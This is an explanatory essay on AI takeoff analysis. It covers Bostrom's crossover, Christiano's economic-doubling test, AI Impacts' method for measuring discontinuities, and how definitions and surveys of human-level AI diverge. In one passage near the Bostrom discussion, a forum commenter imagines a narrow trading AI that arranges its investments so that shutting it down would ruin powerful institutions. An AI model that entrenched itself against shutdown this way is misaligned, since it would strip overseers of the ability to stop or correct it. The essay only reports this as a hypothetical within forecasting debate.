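# Sudden gains in AI capability before human-level general intelligence, and where takeoff analysis should begin

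## What takeoff analysis studies and where it usually starts

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from a chosen starting level of capability to a much higher one. People who study takeoffs mostly want to know how long one will last and how predictable progress will be, since both affect how much anyone can do about it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the vocabulary, expected that a takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to react and developers time to test each system before building a stronger one, while a takeoff lasting an afternoon would not.

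Timing a takeoff requires deciding where it starts, where it ends and what to measure in between, and authors make different choices. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* catalogues about a dozen rival usages. Its author compiled it after finding that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff often meant something unexpected by the words. The traditional starting point is human-level general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, though the exact test varies by author.

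### Bostrom's clock and the crossover

Bostrom defined takeoff as the period between a machine reaching roughly human level and reaching what he called strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, but didn't rule out a slow one.

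His reasoning rests on a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, sets out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter with a given amount of effort. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows twice as fast, but if recalcitrance also doubles, the pace does not change. The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how the two quantities will behave. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall around human level, and effort to rise, at first because a machine that good would attract money and attention.

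Later, the system's own actions would drive its improvement more than people's work on it would. Bostrom called the point where this begins *crossover*, and placed it between human level and the level at which a single system equals all of human civilisation.

An example with invented numbers shows why the point matters. Suppose outside researchers supply 100 units of effort a year and the system supplies 5. If the system becomes twice as productive, total effort rises from 105 to 110, which is barely noticeable. Crossover comes when the system supplies more than 100. Once it supplies 300, doubling its productivity raises the total from 400 to 700, and each improvement noticeably speeds up the next.

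Many technologies feed back into their own development without coming close to this. The reading guide gives Google as an example. Suppose Google makes web search 10 percent faster, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5 percent of their working hours searching. The company then saves 0.05 percent of its work time, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast.

The guide restates Bostrom's chapter as a ten-step argument, which its author did not think held. The step that looked most controversial takes a machine from human level to crossover. It assumes either that the ratio of effort to difficulty is already high enough for explosive growth or that crossover is close. Bostrom's chapter gives no figures for how much effort would grow or where crossover would lie, so it is hard to judge whether either assumption is true. The definition of crossover doesn't settle where it lies either, because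 it depends on who does the work of improving AI, and that work may require only some human skills.

### Christiano's doublings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic growth instead. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling, the takeoff is fast. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* calls a third possibility, in which output never doubles within a year, "no takeoff".

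If yearly world output runs 100, 119, 141, 168, 200, 400, the takeoff is slow, because output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. If it runs 100, 103, 106, 109, 113, 226, the takeoff is fast. Output more than doubles over the last four years, but that period includes the one-year doubling, so it does not count as an earlier four-year doubling.

Even in a slow takeoff, the economy grows at 19 percent a year, and growth can be more abrupt than that figure suggests. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* worked through a case in which AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 and AI output goes from 1/81 to 1/27, 1/9, 1/3, 1 and 3, total output goes from 1.01 to 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4. The last step is the first one-year doubling. Over the previous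 four years, output nearly doubled, from 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though annual growth rose from about 2 percent to 100 percent within five years. If AI output had instead grown tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling would have begun when AI output was only an eighth of human output. The takeoff would be fast because total output would barely have grown before then. In this model, the threshold between slow and fast takeoff is roughly a threefold yearly increase in AI output.

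This test needs only figures for economic output, so no one has to decide whether a machine has reached human level. It can even be applied to periods before AI existed, as AI Impacts did in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). The research group searched estimates of world output reaching far back into prehistory for times when output doubled without ever having doubled before in four times as many years or fewer. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years after 4000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It probably also passed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, although the records for that period are sparse. On these figures, a fast takeoff would have precedents, but none in the last five thousand years.

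The drawback of measuring takeoff by economic output is that output changes only once people use AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, point out that the two definitions diverge if capability rises rapidly inside laboratories before deployment. If a company's system went from human level to strong superintelligence in two months while the company kept it in-house, the takeoff would be complete by Bostrom's definition, but economic output would not have changed. The slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* therefore uses two terms, "capabilities takeoff speed" for how quickly AI improves and "impact takeoff speed" for how quickly its effect on the world grows.

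### Speed, acceleration and discontinuity

Bostrom calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts a long time. Christiano uses the word to mean that a milder boom comes before the extreme one, and other writers have used it to mean smooth. It helps to distinguish three properties that a series of yearly AI capability scores can have: speed, acceleration and discontinuity.

A score that goes 10, 30, 90, 270, 810 is changing fast, but its growth rate is constant. It triples every year, so anyone who had seen the first three figures could have guessed the rest.

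A score that rises from 100 to 102, 106, 115, 133 and 175 in successive years is accelerating, because its growth rate doubles each year, from 2 percent to 4, 8, 16 and 32. Hardly anyone would call its growth fast in the first couple of years.

If a yearly score runs 10, 12, 14, 16, 46, 48, the jump from 16 to 46 is a discontinuity, meaning an advance that puts a measure of progress far above what its past trend predicted. Researchers measure discontinuities in years of past progress. The score had been rising two points a year, so the 30-point jump was fifteen years' worth of past progress in one year. Afterwards the score rises two points a year again.

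Smooth progress can therefore be extremely quick. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would be faster in calendar time than a sudden one, because AI would be helping to build better AI from early on. In a sudden takeoff, developers would make little serious use of AI for that purpose until near the end.

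The line between acceleration and discontinuity is less clear than it looks in the three series, because it depends on which trend the observer extends. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* counts a takeoff as continuous if AI development roughly follows an extrapolation from past progress. But technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, and someone extrapolating in 1800 without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have got the next hundred years badly wrong. It is partly a matter of judgement whether to call that faster progress a break in the trend or part of a trend that was speeding up all along.

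### A typical model and its scope

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which began publishing in 2021, illustrates how takeoff analysis usually sets its scope. Its members set out to turn the arguments about existential risk from AI into a network of linked questions, so that a user could answer the basic ones and see what those answers implied for the rest. The part on takeoff, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, centers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do.

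The project's discontinuity question is whether there will be a sudden jump from weaker AI to HLMI, from HLMI to something much more capable, or both. A jump to HLMI could happen if the last piece of the design makes all the others work. The project's example is whole brain emulation, which means copying a human brain in software. An emulation project that is 99 percent complete presumably has far less than 99 percent of the final capability. A jump to HLMI could also happen if few breakthroughs remain, so that the last one accounts for much of the remaining progress. A jump from HLMI could happen if so much computing hardware is already available that the first such system can immediately run in many copies or at high speed.

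The authors treat an intelligence explosion separately. They define it as a process in which HLMI speeds up the development of HLMI hardware or software until progress becomes nearly vertical over a large range. They expect a software-driven explosion if three conditions hold: further improvements do not become steeply harder, no ceiling sits just above human ability, and progress is limited mainly by intelligence rather than by physical processes that cannot be sped up. Years of slower growth could separate the arrival of HLMI from the explosion, but by this definition the explosion cannot begin before HLMI exists.

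In this model, takeoff speed is how fast the world economy grows once HLMI has matured as a technology. The last of the four questions is whether many projects will have comparable HLMI or only a few. The four questions were used to summarise some well-known positions, including those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued for a sudden takeoff by a single system, and the economist Robin Hanson, who argued against him.

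| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Discontinuity around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| HLMI spread across many projects | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

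All four rows concern the arrival of HLMI or what follows it. If an AI far short of HLMI became, within a few months, much better than any person at breaking into computer systems, that would not count as a discontinuity in this model. Neither would a doubling in the pace of AI research caused by systems that could do little besides AI research.

The paper acknowledges that its model is simplified, since it mostly treats intelligence, capability and economic usefulness as one quantity. It gives a deliberately cartoonish example of how that can go wrong. In the example, ten times the computing power takes a language model from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy at prediction. The smaller model could plan a day ahead and write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company. Usefulness has jumped, even though the gain in accuracy is exactly on trend. The paper adds that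 nearly all the evidence about sudden jumps comes from measures like accuracy, and that better evidence about usefulness might not arrive until HLMI is close.

*Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, a wiki page that sorts the same debate, includes a column that the project's summary lacks, on whether the world changes significantly before AI reaches the critical threshold. It lists "no" for Yudkowsky and "yes" for Christiano and Hanson. Much of their disagreement is therefore about a period that is left out when takeoff is measured from human-level AI. Some authors have chosen other starting points for this reason. Tobias Baumann would track the share of world economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for, since he expects AI to surpass people in some fields well before others. Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* starts measuring when AI can do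 a fifth of the economy's cognitive tasks.

Readers of Bostrom's book raised early on the possibility that the most important change comes before AI reaches human level. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argued that the first program good at improving algorithms need not be a full artificial mind with plans for the real world, and that its users could run it on its own code. Another suggested that a takeoff might not need general intelligence, only a system that excelled in one critical field, such as finance or warfare, and could keep people from shutting it down. As a prompt to the imagination, this commenter described a trading system that arranges its investments so that stopping it would ruin powerful institutions. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but neither Bostrom's clock nor the HLMI model would register such changes as they happened.

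## Why human-level general intelligence is hard to define

Measuring takeoff from human-level AI is only useful if observers can tell when AI has reached that level. People differ enormously in what they can do, so anyone comparing a machine with them has to decide which people, tasks and conditions to use. Published definitions of human-level AI, which most authors now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), differ in these choices, so a system can meet one definition years before it meets another.

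### The choices behind the phrase

Whether an AI counts as human-level depends on which humans it is compared with. A program that translates Finnish clumsily is far better at Finnish than the median adult, who speaks none, but far worse than the median professional translator. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, required machines to beat the median person paid to do a task, on more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI against people, would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A much stricter definition, collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), requires AI to outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. If the comparison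 is with all of humanity working together, the standard is roughly Bostrom's strong superintelligence, which is where he thought a takeoff would end.

Most definitions leave out physical work, but they differ on how much of the other work a machine has to do. A system that handled 95 percent of a lawyer's tasks but forgot every client overnight would pass a 90 percent threshold, even though it couldn't replace the lawyer.

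Definitions also differ on how much the AI may cost. The AI Impacts survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked AI researchers about machines that do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lets AI cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If a person charges $50 for a piece of work, a machine that does it for $200 meets the second cost condition but not the first. Speed raises the same problem. Burnell and colleagues point out that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours, but they treat speed as something to measure alongside cognitive ability, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections.

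Learning time also complicates the definition, because people start most jobs unable to do them. The HLMI definition in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* counts both the tasks a machine can already do and those it can learn quickly relative to a person. A system that knew no accountancy but could master it in a week would qualify. A definition based only on present performance would exclude that system, and might include one that knew accountancy thoroughly but could never learn next year's tax rules.

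Tools also complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

Finally, the human standard can stay fixed or move. The 2019 survey compared machines with workers of 2019, and the Forecasting Research Institute uses the performance of professionals in 2025. Suppose a system matches a 2025 programmer, but by then programmers who use AI get three times as much done. The system meets the fixed standard but falls well short of the moving one. A moving standard can keep rising for as long as AI makes people more productive, because each new system is compared with people who use earlier ones.

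### From many skills to one verdict

Once the tests and the people are chosen, there still has to be a rule for turning a long list of results into a yes or a no. That rule can change when a machine counts as HLMI. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* defines HLMI as doing almost all relevant tasks, so a machine can fail at a few and still qualify. The AI Impacts survey requires every task, so HLMI has not arrived if people still do even one task better or more cheaply.

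Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, tried to grade systems instead of classifying each one as AGI or not. Modelled on the standard levels of driving automation, it rated systems by depth (how well they perform compared with people) and breadth (the range of tasks on which they perform that well). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the grades in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The general systems of around 2024 rated only "Emerging", the grade below Competent. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, rated Virtuoso, but as a narrow system.

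The grades for depth are much finer than those for breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the framework for treating a system as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. Also, because the framework only requires a system to perform well on "most" tasks, one at the 99th percentile on 60 percent of tasks and useless at the rest could arguably count as a Virtuoso general system, even though it could not be relied on to run an office.

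*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but 4 for visual processing and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience.

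Below 100, the total works like an average of the ten ability scores. But a system counts as AGI only if it scores 100, which requires full marks for all ten abilities, so a single weak ability disqualifies it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to define AGI, makes the same point that a system with uneven abilities fails such tests because they require parity across all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 while having a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

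Burnell and colleagues propose ranking a system against a human sample on each of ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, and looking at the resulting profile instead of a total score. They write that a system above the median on all ten can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, and that one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match those of almost anyone in it.

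Most people would fail even the lower of those two standards, which requires being better than the median person at all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass. People who are good at one kind of mental work tend to be good at others, so the true share is higher, but it has to be below half.

The date when AI reaches human level can vary widely depending on which rule is used, as the invented example in the table shows. The table scores one line of AI systems on five skills over four years, with 1 as the human standard. The percentages are each skill's share of the work's economic value.

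| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (10%) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Programming (30%) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Writing (30%) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Visual perception (25%) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Learning on the job (5%) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| **Average score** | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.78 | 3.20 |
| **Share of value at human level or above** | 0% | 70% | 95% | 100% |
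| **Minimum score** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Measured by its average ability, AI reaches human level in year 2, when it can barely learn on the job. If the test is doing 90 percent of the work, measured by value, it reaches human level in year 3. Measured by its weakest ability, it gets there in year 4, when it is already eight times as good as people at mathematics. If superintelligence arrives in year 6, the same systems give a takeoff of four, three or two years, depending on the definition of human level.

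Each rule also depends on further choices. If learning on the job and visual perception each made up 15 percent of the value, the share in year 3 would be 85 percent, and the second date would move to year 4. The average depends on whether superhuman scores earn extra credit, which Hendrycks and colleagues do not give. If the table capped every score at 1, the averages for years 2 and 3 would fall to 0.76 and 0.90, and the average would reach 1 only when the minimum did.

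Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, ran a similar comparison on the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published, using a family of averages:

Overall score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the separate abilities, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p gives low scores more weight, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. GPT-5 scores 58 percent when p is 1, 50 percent when p is 0.5, 16 percent when p is 0 (the geometric mean) and zero when p is −1. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for p from −1 to 1 and gives GPT-5 24 percent.

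The 16 percent is partly an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. The geometric mean of any list that includes a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. But the geometric mean really is sensitive to a single very low score, so the size of a gain can depend heavily on which average is used. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. That improvement raises the ordinary average from 58 to 61 percent, but it raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 55 percent.

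### The uneven profile of 2026 systems

The choice of rule would matter less if AI improved at everything at roughly the same rate, because the rules would then give similar dates. But the systems of late 2026 are much better at some tasks than others. In the same month that AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, published a test on which leading models still made mistakes we wouldn't expect from a child. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming.

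The Google researchers wrote questions that were easy to explain and needed no expertise, but that at least one AI model in a panel got wrong. They then wrote variants of each question that changed details such as names or layout but kept the task the same. Four people tried each original question with nothing more than pen and paper, and the researchers kept it only if at least three solved it. Further checks left 136 families of four questions, or 544 in all. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times, without letting the models search the web or run code.

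Their main measure also depends on how often a system has to succeed, which most definitions of human level leave out. It is the chance, estimated from the six attempts, that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen right answers in total. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8 percent of single answers right and all sixteen right for 92.4 percent of families. The top five models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 percent on single answers to 63.0 percent on all sixteen. The top five could always get at least one of the sixteen right, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether.

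About 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow pointed. Letting the models reason for longer did little to reduce these errors. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its score on the stricter measure from 55.1 to 97.5 percent for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent for vision tasks.

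On the full set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, at 76 percent, and best on vision, at 84 percent. Models showed the opposite pattern, with 98 percent on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83 percent on vision. The two sets of questions differed, so only the order of the categories is comparable. But across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the tasks that people did better on. Because the order of difficulty is partly reversed, an improving machine spends a long period ahead of people on some tasks and behind on others. If the same tasks were difficult for both, it would overtake people at a recognisable point.

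The test is better evidence that people and the best models have different weaknesses than that either is more reliable. The researchers chose questions that models had failed, so the scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, although 16 of the 18 models came out after the question-writing had finished. More importantly, nobody measured whether a person could get sixteen answers right. Each person answered only the original questions, once each, and got 90.8 percent right on those that made it into the final test. If their errors fell at random, they would get sixteen in a row only about 21 percent of the time. The real figure could be much higher, because errors cluster on particular questions. The same calculation gives 23 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which actually achieved 63 percent.

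### How wording moves forecasts

Forecasts of human-level AI have the same ambiguities. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed researchers and received 2,778 responses. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50 percent chance by 2047. Others estimated when the same would be true of every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. Their combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

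The gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations is hard to justify, since a job is more or less a bundle of tasks. A machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, or come close. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three editions of the survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and do not know the cause. They note that respondents asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In a 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest two more possible explanations. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may have pictured employers actually adopting the machines, even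 though the question told them to consider only feasibility.

The last misreading is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues make it in their RAND review. They describe the survey's full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's instructions ruled out that interpretation.

Smaller changes in wording matter too. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. For the question about tasks, respondents put a 50% chance 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The survey is also a poor guide to dates. According to the preprint, respondents thought AI would need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but AI solved one in about three years.

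A more recent survey used a much more specific definition. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of forecasting). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

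The definition still leaves some ambiguity. The milestone depends on a majority opinion among the panellists, so they were partly forecasting one another's judgement. A footnote to the published results also describes the milestone differently, as AI outperforming the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Even with a careful definition, the range of forecast dates was wide. The experts' median forecast gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065, assuming that it comes this century. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about timing, since people with similar training who look at the same data in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions.

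### Whether human level is worth marking

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued in the online discussion of Christiano's 2018 proposal that human-level intelligence is a bad concept and that Bostrom measured takeoff between the wrong points. He thought the strategically important points were when an AI first becomes capable of serious technical work and when its owner, or the AI itself, gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to override all rivals. In his view, an AI could reach the first point before it was much better than individual people at virtually everything, but even that level of ability would not be enough for the second. Bensinger also complained that Bostrom had not made clear whether superintelligence meant exceeding people as they were in 2014 or people who had been keeping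 pace with AI.

Bensinger proposed two other thresholds. The first is whether an AI is as good as the average engineer at technical work in at least one real, messy field of science. The second is whether it is strong enough to prevent anyone from deploying a competing AGI. An uneven system could pass the first while failing half the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The first threshold still relies on a human standard, and people could argue about what counts as average or messy, but only for one field rather than the whole of human ability. The second needs no human standard, but it would be very hard to check before someone tried it.

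Christiano, who disagreed with Bensinger's colleagues about much else, also doubted that the period after human level was the one to study. He expected only months to pass between AI that was better than people at everything and an explosive transformation of the world. But if nobody had worked out how to align AI with human interests, he expected people to be dead before AI reached that level, so he thought the length of the interval didn't affect what anyone should do about alignment. His argument depends on a strict definition of human level, based on AI's weakest skill. If the definition is based on average skill, as in the invented example, AI could reach human level while much of the danger still lay ahead.

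Hendrycks and colleagues also separate AGI from the capabilities that would matter most strategically, such as engineering a pandemic or carrying out the whole process of AI research without human input. They write that AI with such capabilities could arrive before or after AGI.

Defenders of human level usually argue that a marker can be rough and still be useful. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* draws HLMI as a line on its graphs but says that it may be a range. Forecasts give this defence some support. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues found that forecasts had moved in the same direction across several definitions, so any of them would have been adequate for someone who wanted to know only whether experts thought advanced AI was getting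 closer.

How precisely human level must be defined to mark the start of a takeoff depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Suppose definitions differ by up to three years on when AI reaches human level. That hardly matters if the takeoff lasts thirty years, but a two-year takeoff could be over by one definition before it has begun by another.

Loose definitions of AGI can also make people who expect the same future appear to disagree about takeoff speed. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra complains that people often water down the definition of AGI. Cotra writes that those who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a milder version in mind, which makes them appear to expect a longer takeoff than they do. Suppose two people both expect a capable but patchy AI in 2027, one that can do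 everything in 2031, and radical superintelligence in 2032. If the first person calls the 2027 system AGI and the second reserves the term for the 2031 system, they will report takeoffs of five years and one year.

Cotra prefers to ask how fast physical technology advances once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields make in each calendar year. This is much easier to picture than a ratio of intelligences, but it would be slow to register some takeoffs. In the fast scenario Cotra describes, software improvements make AI vastly superhuman within months, and physical technology hardly changes until that has happened.

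## How a jump in AI capability is identified

Cotra measures progress by the number of years it would have taken at an earlier pace, and AI Impacts measures the size of discontinuities the same way. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses "discontinuity" to mean a jump that a particular technological advance produces. The method doesn't require deciding what counts as human-level, so it works just as well for an AI that is good at only one thing.

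### The procedure

AI Impacts' method comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a measure, such as the rating of the best chess program, and collect its past records.
2. Decide what shape the past trend has, usually a straight line or steady percentage growth, and work out how much progress it made per year.
3. Extend the trend to the date of the new record, which gives the value an observer would have expected.
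4. Subtract the expected value from the observed one, and divide by past yearly progress.

Size of jump in years = (observed value − expected value) / past yearly progress

In a worked example from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), a study of historical trends, the record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. The expected record today is therefore 610. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units above the trend, a jump of 95 years at the earlier rate. The researchers get the same result by counting the whole gain of 200 units as 100 years of progress, then subtracting the five years that actually passed.

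Subtracting the elapsed time matters when records are far apart. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once, the jump does not count as a discontinuity under the method described by AI Impacts (2019).

The group's example from AI is computer chess. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated chess programs since the 1980s, and in 2007 the best program's rating rose by a little over five years' worth of progress at previous rates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the top rating stood at 2,800 and had been rising by 40 points a year. If it reached 3,010 a year later, the 210-point gain would equal 5.25 years of progress at the earlier rate (210 divided by 40). Since one year of progress was expected, the program would be 4.25 years ahead of the trend.

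That may explain a small discrepancy in AI Impacts' figures. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes chess progress as so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. This is probably the same jump with the elapsed year subtracted. The jump is small by either figure. The later study counts only jumps of at least ten years, classing those of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of at least 100 years as large, so it lists no chess discontinuity between 1984 and 2018.

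### How the choices affect the answer

The formula is simple, but the first two steps leave a lot to the person doing the sum.

Whether a technology counts as a jump can depend on the choice of measure alone. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destruction, so there may have been no jump in cost-effectiveness. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while a ship needed more than a week. For messages longer than about 1,400 words, though, the ship was still faster. Grace found a jump of about 2,000 years by measuring the speed of a 140-character message, but would have found none by measuring the time taken to deliver a novel.

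Whether a result counts as a jump also depends on the scale. Suppose a measure doubles every year, going 100, 200, 400, 800, 1,600. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes, these figures form a straight line and the last one is on trend. On a linear scale, the first four figures rise by an average of 233 a year, so the expected fifth figure is 1,033, and the actual figure is above that by 2.4 years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump would look bigger each following year, even though the measure still doubles annually.

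Even on the right scale, the amount of improvement in a typical year varies widely between fields. A tenfold improvement is about 116 years of progress for a technology that improves by 2 percent a year, but only 3.3 years for one that doubles annually. To get ten years ahead of its trend, the faster technology would have to be about a thousand times better than expected. An improvement that would astonish people in a slow field may therefore not count as a jump in a fast one.

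The assumed shape of the trend made the most dramatic difference for the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858 that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for the overall record, had grown more like a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising and which approaches infinity at a fixed date. On that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Changing the assumed trend had the opposite effect on land speed records. They contain no jump of more than ten years when measured against a single straight line, but four when the analyst breaks the history into several straight lines.

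AI Impacts deals with some of this by having a researcher judge whether each jump is *robust*, meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. If the earlier records are few or erratic, even a big gap between the new record and the best-fitting line is not very surprising. This rule is sensible but subjective, so two careful people could disagree about a borderline case.

The method also treats the first entry in a series separately, because every new product would otherwise count as an infinitely large jump. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. When its maker finished the first one, the world total rose from zero to one. Past yearly progress was zero, so the formula for the size of the jump divides by zero. Counts of "tasks that only AI can do" or "theorems proved by AI" have the same problem, since they were zero until recently.

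AI Impacts argues that this rule should not exclude the events that matter most, because an important new technology nearly always serves some older purpose and so should show up on a broader measure that was already above zero. The first aeroplane started a new series for flying machines, for example, but its speed can be compared with that of earlier transport. Similarly, if an AI suddenly acquired a new trait that transformed the economy, there would also be a jump in something like the ability to turn resources into profit. The group admits that it may not have looked properly at very broad measures, so this is more an argument about where to look than a finding.

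### How often jumps have happened

In its first review, AI Impacts concluded that jumps of more than ten years' progress were rare on measures that people naturally care about. It had verified about five and knew of several other likely cases.

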